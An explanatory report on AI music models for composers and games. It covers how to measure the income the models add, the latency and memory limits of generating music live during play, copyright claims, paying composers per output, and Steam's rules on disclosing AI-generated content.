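Total sales in the Listening Space wouldn't show whether the tool adds to composers' income. A £150 sale helps the composer who makes it, and composers in general, if the client would otherwise have used Suno. If the client would have hired a different composer, the sale helps her at a colleague's expense, and if the client would have paid her £600, it leaves her worse off.

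Khaos could measure how much the models add to composers' income by opening the Listening Space to a random half of its early-access composers first and comparing them with the half still waiting. Suppose that after a year the first group has averaged £20,000 from ordinary commissions and £1,500 from their models, while the waiting group has averaged £21,000 from commissions. The models would have added £500 per composer, and the other £1,000 would have replaced income they would have earned anyway.

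With only 200 composers, however, chance could easily hide a £500 gain. Freelance income varies a lot. If its standard deviation were £15,000, the margin of error in comparing two groups of 100 would be about £4,200 either way. Comparing each composer's income with her own from the previous year would help. If the changes had a standard deviation of £6,000, the margin would fall to about £1,700, still more than three times the gain.

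Khaos should therefore collect evidence about each sale as well. It could record whether the client had hired the composer before, and ask what the client would have done without her model. Clients may not answer accurately, but a composer whose model sells almost entirely to her old clients should suspect that it is replacing her own work. She should also log the hours she spends finishing each cue and how many session players she hires, since she could earn more from her model while the players on her earlier scores get fewer bookings.

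## Generating music in real time inside a game

Khaos models produce audio that a person can check before using it. Green hopes they will eventually run inside games, on players' own machines, and generate music during play, though Khaos doesn't offer this yet. Boucher quotes Green as saying that "an AI model is effectively an advanced interactive music system". Games already have interactive music systems that work well, so a live model would have to do something those systems can't.

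### How game music reacts to the player now

In most games, the composer records the music in pieces. Audio middleware, the software between a game and its sound files, selects which pieces to play using rules about the state of the game. It can add or remove layers within a piece (vertical remixing) or move from one section to another (horizontal resequencing).

Audiokinetic makes Wwise, a widely used program for controlling sound in games. In *Spirit of the North 2*, the game's code sends Wwise the current phase of a boss fight. The music grows more intense with each phase and softens when the boss is vulnerable, according to Audiokinetic's *Driving Narrative and Emotion Through Music Systems*. Audiokinetic's *The Interactive Music of Wylde Flowers* describes a farming game in which the instruments change when the player walks to a new area. The new version starts at the same point in the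 piece, so the harmony continues.

In a hypothetical scene, a player explores a warehouse, sets off an alarm and fights the guards. The music runs at 120 beats a minute with four beats to a bar, so each bar lasts two seconds.

| | Recorded in advance | Chosen during play |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A two-minute loop with separate strings, bass and piano | Which layers play, depending on how close the guards are |
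| Alarm | A short brass hit and a percussion layer that fits the loop | The brass plays at once, and the percussion joins on the next beat |
| Combat | A faster-sounding piece at the same tempo, with a two-bar transition | The transition starts at the next bar line |

The percussion may take half a second to enter and the transition may take up to two seconds, but the brass hit masks the delay. The composer can also listen to every combination of layers before the game comes out.

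The main weakness of recorded game music is repetition. *Procedural Music Generation Systems in Games* (Luo and Reiss, 2025) reports that most games have between one and four hours of music, while people may play them for dozens or hundreds of hours. Some games reduce repetition by generating music from rules. *Spore* assembles its music from many short samples, and *Genesis Noir* turns the player's clicks and mouse movements into jazz melodies over a recorded backing.

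Studios have been wary of going further because generated music is "often unpredictable and can be difficult to control", according to an earlier survey quoted in *An adaptive music generation architecture for games* (2022). Players may like the results, though. In *Adaptive Music Composition for Games*, Hutchings and McCormack (2019) tested two games with a system that composes music during play, and players found both more immersive than with their original soundtracks. That system worked with notes, so the result is better evidence for adaptive music than for the audio models Khaos would probably use.

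### Turning a game's state into music

Middleware can respond to an alarm by switching on a percussion file. A model has no such file, so the game has to describe the music it needs. The code could combine the guards' number, distance and alertness into a threat score, $w$, between 0 and 1, and use it to blend two styles:

$$c = (1-w)\,c_{\text{calm}} + w\,c_{\text{combat}}$$

Here $c_{\text{calm}}$ and $c_{\text{combat}}$ are lists of numbers that an encoder makes from text descriptions or recordings, and $c$ is the blend that the model receives. If the alarm raises $w$ to 0.3, the blend is 70% calm and 30% combat. Luo and Reiss describe research systems that similarly reduce the state of the game to an emotion and a level of intensity.

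The music might not sound more dangerous in proportion to the score. For example, the model might add no drums until the score reaches 0.6, so the composer would have to adjust the scale by ear. Google's cloud service Lyria RealTime offers more direct controls, including tempo, key, density and switches for individual instruments, according to *DEMON* (2026).

A model can also be slow to change the music's mood because it bases new music on what it has just played. Novack, Brade and colleagues (2026) found in *Live Music Diffusion Models* that their model kept following its earlier music after they changed the text prompt. Part of their solution was to remove the oldest music from the model's input once the new prompt became dominant.

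### Why a fast model can still react late

A live model generates music in short chunks because nobody knows what the player will do next. Each chunk continues the previous one and must be ready before that one ends, or the music stops. In *Live Music Models* (2025), Google DeepMind's Lyria Team also requires a live model to respond quickly to its controls, which is a separate problem from generating audio quickly.

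Take a model that needs 0.5 seconds to make a two-second chunk. It uses only a quarter of the available time. But if the alarm sounds just after a chunk begins, the new mood has to wait almost two seconds for the next one. The time needed to compute the chunk adds to the delay:

$$k + m \;\le\; \text{delay} \;\le\; \tau + k + m$$

- $\tau$ is the length of a chunk.
- $k$ is the time it takes to compute.
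- $m$ is a safety margin, the time between finishing a chunk and playing it.

With no margin, the player hears the change between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds after the alarm. But an explosion could keep the processor busy and stretch the computation to 0.8 seconds, leaving 0.3 seconds of silence. A margin of 0.5 seconds would prevent that gap but raise the delay to between 1 and 3 seconds.

If the program instead starts each chunk as early as possible, the margin is 1.5 seconds and the delay is between two and four seconds. This fits Magenta's figures for Google's first Magenta RealTime model, which used two-second chunks and had a minimum delay of two seconds and a typical delay of about three.

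A two-second delay isn't necessarily too long, since the recorded version of the warehouse scene can wait that long for a bar line. Two-second chunks can also line up with the bars at 120 beats a minute, but at 90 a bar lasts 2.67 seconds, so the mood could change mid-bar unless the chunks were longer.

The studio could keep the recorded brass hit to cover the wait. It could also have the game request the music before it is needed. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (2025) notes that engineers have long dealt with delays by predicting what will happen and scheduling the response in advance. Prediction is easier in a game because its code controls the guards. If a guard takes three seconds to reach the alarm, the code can request tenser music when he starts running, though it would have to reverse the request if the player stopped him.

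Another option is to compute calm, alarm and combat versions of every chunk and play whichever fits. In this example, the computation would take 1.5 seconds out of every two.

Shorter chunks reduce the delay but leave less time to compute each one. *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance* (2026) reports a diffusion model that could not keep up when each cycle covered 0.75 seconds of music. A full cycle took 0.889 seconds, even though nothing else was using the workstation's graphics card. A version trained to generate in fewer steps cut generation time to about a fifth.

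### What current models can do

The most promising model for games is Magenta RealTime 2, which Google released in June 2026 with weights that anyone can download. It generates audio in frames of 40 milliseconds and responds in about 0.2 seconds, according to Magenta. The smaller version, with 230 million weights, runs live on any MacBook with an Apple chip. The larger one has 2.4 billion and needs at least an M3 Pro or M2 Max.

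Both versions accept notes as well as text and recordings, so a composer could write the melody and chords herself and let the model perform them in a style that changes with the action. Supplying notes would also help with long pieces. Google DeepMind's *Model Card for Magenta RealTime 2* (2026) says the model uses only about the last 20 seconds of music, so it couldn't repeat a theme from three minutes earlier unless the game supplied the notes again.

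The model card lists video games among the possible uses. At release, it described support for fine-tuning on a musician's own catalogue as "coming soon". Without fine-tuning, a composer can steer the model with recordings of her cues but can't train it on them. Steering would probably capture less of her sound than training.

Stability AI's small models generate whole clips. The company designed Stable Audio Open Small, released in 2025, to run on phone processors. It makes clips of up to 11 seconds. The small Stable Audio 3 music model can make two minutes of music. Evans and colleagues report that on a MacBook Pro M4, it generates five seconds of audio in 0.70 seconds using only the main processor, or in 0.23 seconds when it also uses the laptop's graphics and AI hardware.

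This small model joins new music to old less smoothly than the larger ones do, so generating music between scenes would be more practical than repeatedly extending the previous clip. The same laptop can make two minutes of music in three to six seconds, so a game could create a new exploration loop during a loading screen and pass it to the middleware as an ordinary audio file. The game wouldn't have to meet a deadline every two seconds, and the player would hear less repetition.

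Diffusion models can also be converted into live models without being retrained from scratch. Novack and colleagues did the first stage of this conversion in under eight hours of GPU time. After further training, the model took about 30 milliseconds to generate a block of music on a workstation graphics card. The extra training also made its output deteriorate less over two minutes of continuous music. They ran a related version on a gaming laptop to transform a musician's live playing. If the Workshop adapts a diffusion model, Khaos might be able to convert composers' models in a similar way.

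Sound quality is still a problem for some live systems. *LiveBand* (2026) describes a model that accompanies a musician. On an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming graphics card, it generates audio about twice as fast as the audio plays. Listeners rated its sound quality at 2.6, compared with 3.9 for real recordings.

### What a game can spare

These speeds come from tests of the music models alone, but a game also has to draw its world and control its characters. At 60 frames a second, it has 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. A model that used a quarter of a processor's time would take more than 4 milliseconds of each frame if the game spread the work evenly. LiveBand averages 44 milliseconds for each step, which is longer than two frames, so a game would need to run it alongside the graphics without delaying them. The music most needs to change during fights, when the game is often busiest.

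Memory may be harder to find. The small Stable Audio 3 model uses 1.9 gigabytes to generate 30 seconds of music, almost a fifth of the 10 gigabytes an Xbox Series S has in total. At two bytes per weight, Magenta RealTime 2's weights take about 0.5 gigabytes in the smaller version and 4.8 in the larger, and both versions also need working memory. By comparison, a game that plays four uncompressed stereo layers and keeps two seconds of each in memory needs about 1.4 megabytes.

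Luo and Reiss name the computing power required as one reason game developers don't adopt research systems. Developers can reduce this requirement by storing a model's weights less precisely. Modrzejewski and colleagues mention software that uses this method to run a recent open model on single-board computers, but generating music fast enough to follow a fight in a game is harder than just running the model.

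Google built its live software for Apple chips, but most big-budget games are for Windows PCs and consoles, so each platform would need its own version. The studio would also need recorded music for players with older machines that couldn't run the model. It would then be paying for both a conventional score and a live system, so this is a poor way to save money.

Running the model locally also threatens the composer's ownership of it. Every copy of the game would contain her weights, and somebody would probably extract them, as players already do with game soundtracks. If the weights were shared online, she would lose trade secret protection. The studio could keep the model on a server instead, but that would add network delay and running costs, and the music would stop if the connection dropped.

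### Music that nobody has heard

A composer can't rework music that is generated during play, so its copyright protection is as weak as that of any other unedited AI output. There is also nobody checking its quality before the player hears it.

Testing can catch common faults but not rare ones. Suppose testers listen to 1,000 hours of music without hearing a burst of noise or a tune copied from someone else's record. The true rate could still be as high as three faults per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. If a million people each played for ten hours, that rate would produce 30,000 faults. Testers could also miss a copied tune if they didn't know the original.

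Software could check each chunk for silence or distortion and switch to recorded music if it found either. The game should also save the controls, the preceding music and the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise or random choices). The studio could then try to recreate any problem a player reported, although different graphics cards may produce slightly different results.

A safer alternative is to generate the variations during development. A composer could make and approve 20 hours of music, which would take about 1.2 gigabytes at a typical streaming quality. Middleware could choose from it instantly, and the music would play on any machine that can run the game. This would solve most of the repetition problem, so live generation makes sense mainly when the music must respond to events nobody could prepare for.

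Players who post recordings of the game could receive copyright claims. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference recordings that rights holders provide. If a distributor has submitted one of the composer's old cues and her model repeats eight bars of it, the system might flag a player's video, even though the studio had permission to use the model. A studio can usually arrange exemptions for a finished soundtrack in advance, but it can't list music that the model will generate during play.

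Someone could also record the generated music, release it as their own and trigger claims against other players whose games produced something similar. Usage records would help the studio dispute those claims, and so would the watermark if it survived video compression.

If the claim is justified, the studio may have to pay for it alone. Google DeepMind's terms for Magenta RealTime 2 make developers and their users "solely responsible for outputs". A studio that built its system on that model couldn't expect Google to cover a claim, and the wording could make players responsible too.

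### Counting music on a million machines

Khaos's system of tracing and paying for each output would be very hard to apply to live play. A million people playing for ten hours each would generate 18 billion two-second chunks. Even the retraining method for small catalogues, which needs thousands of calculations per output, would be far too slow.

The studio could pay the composer a fixed fee or a small amount for every copy sold. At 2p a copy, a million sales would earn the composer £20,000, and players' machines wouldn't have to report anything. Paying for each hour of play would follow use more closely, but it would miss offline play unless the game reported it later. The composer would also need the right to check the studio's figures.

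Khaos could divide the money among her collaborators by tracing a random sample of chunks. If a cellist's true share were 20%, a sample of 10,000 independent chunks would usually estimate it to within 0.8 percentage points. A larger sample wouldn't correct a consistent bias in the attribution method, though.

The *Content Survey* from Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, suggests ways for developers to cover the cost of an outside AI service that charges for each request. They can use the game's price, small purchases during play, a subscription or a paid add-on. A local model avoids server charges, but the developer still has to pay the composer's fee. The game's price is probably the best place to recover that fee, since players are unlikely to pay extra for background music.

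### What Steam requires

Steam requires developers to disclose generative AI content, including music, and divides it into two kinds. Pre-generated content is anything developers make with the help of AI tools during development, which would include a cue from the Khaos Workshop. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game is running.

Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that developers don't have to disclose tools that only make their work more efficient, such as coding assistants. They must separately state whether the game generates images, audio, text or other content during play. The duty to disclose applies even if the composer consents and owns the model, because it depends on the use of AI, not on who trained the model.

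For live content, developers must also describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Steam kept this requirement when it rewrote the form, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. With a music model, the main legal risk is probably copyright infringement. A studio could explain that players can't type their own prompts, that the software checks for close copies of known recordings, and that the game has recorded music to fall back on.

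Valve compares the survey answers with the game before release, though its reviewers can hear only a small sample of what a live model might produce. Once Valve has approved the game, the developer must contact Steam Support to change the survey, for example if an update adds live music. Players can report a game at any time, and copyright holders can send Valve a formal notice. The studio would then have to work out what its game had played on a player's computer.
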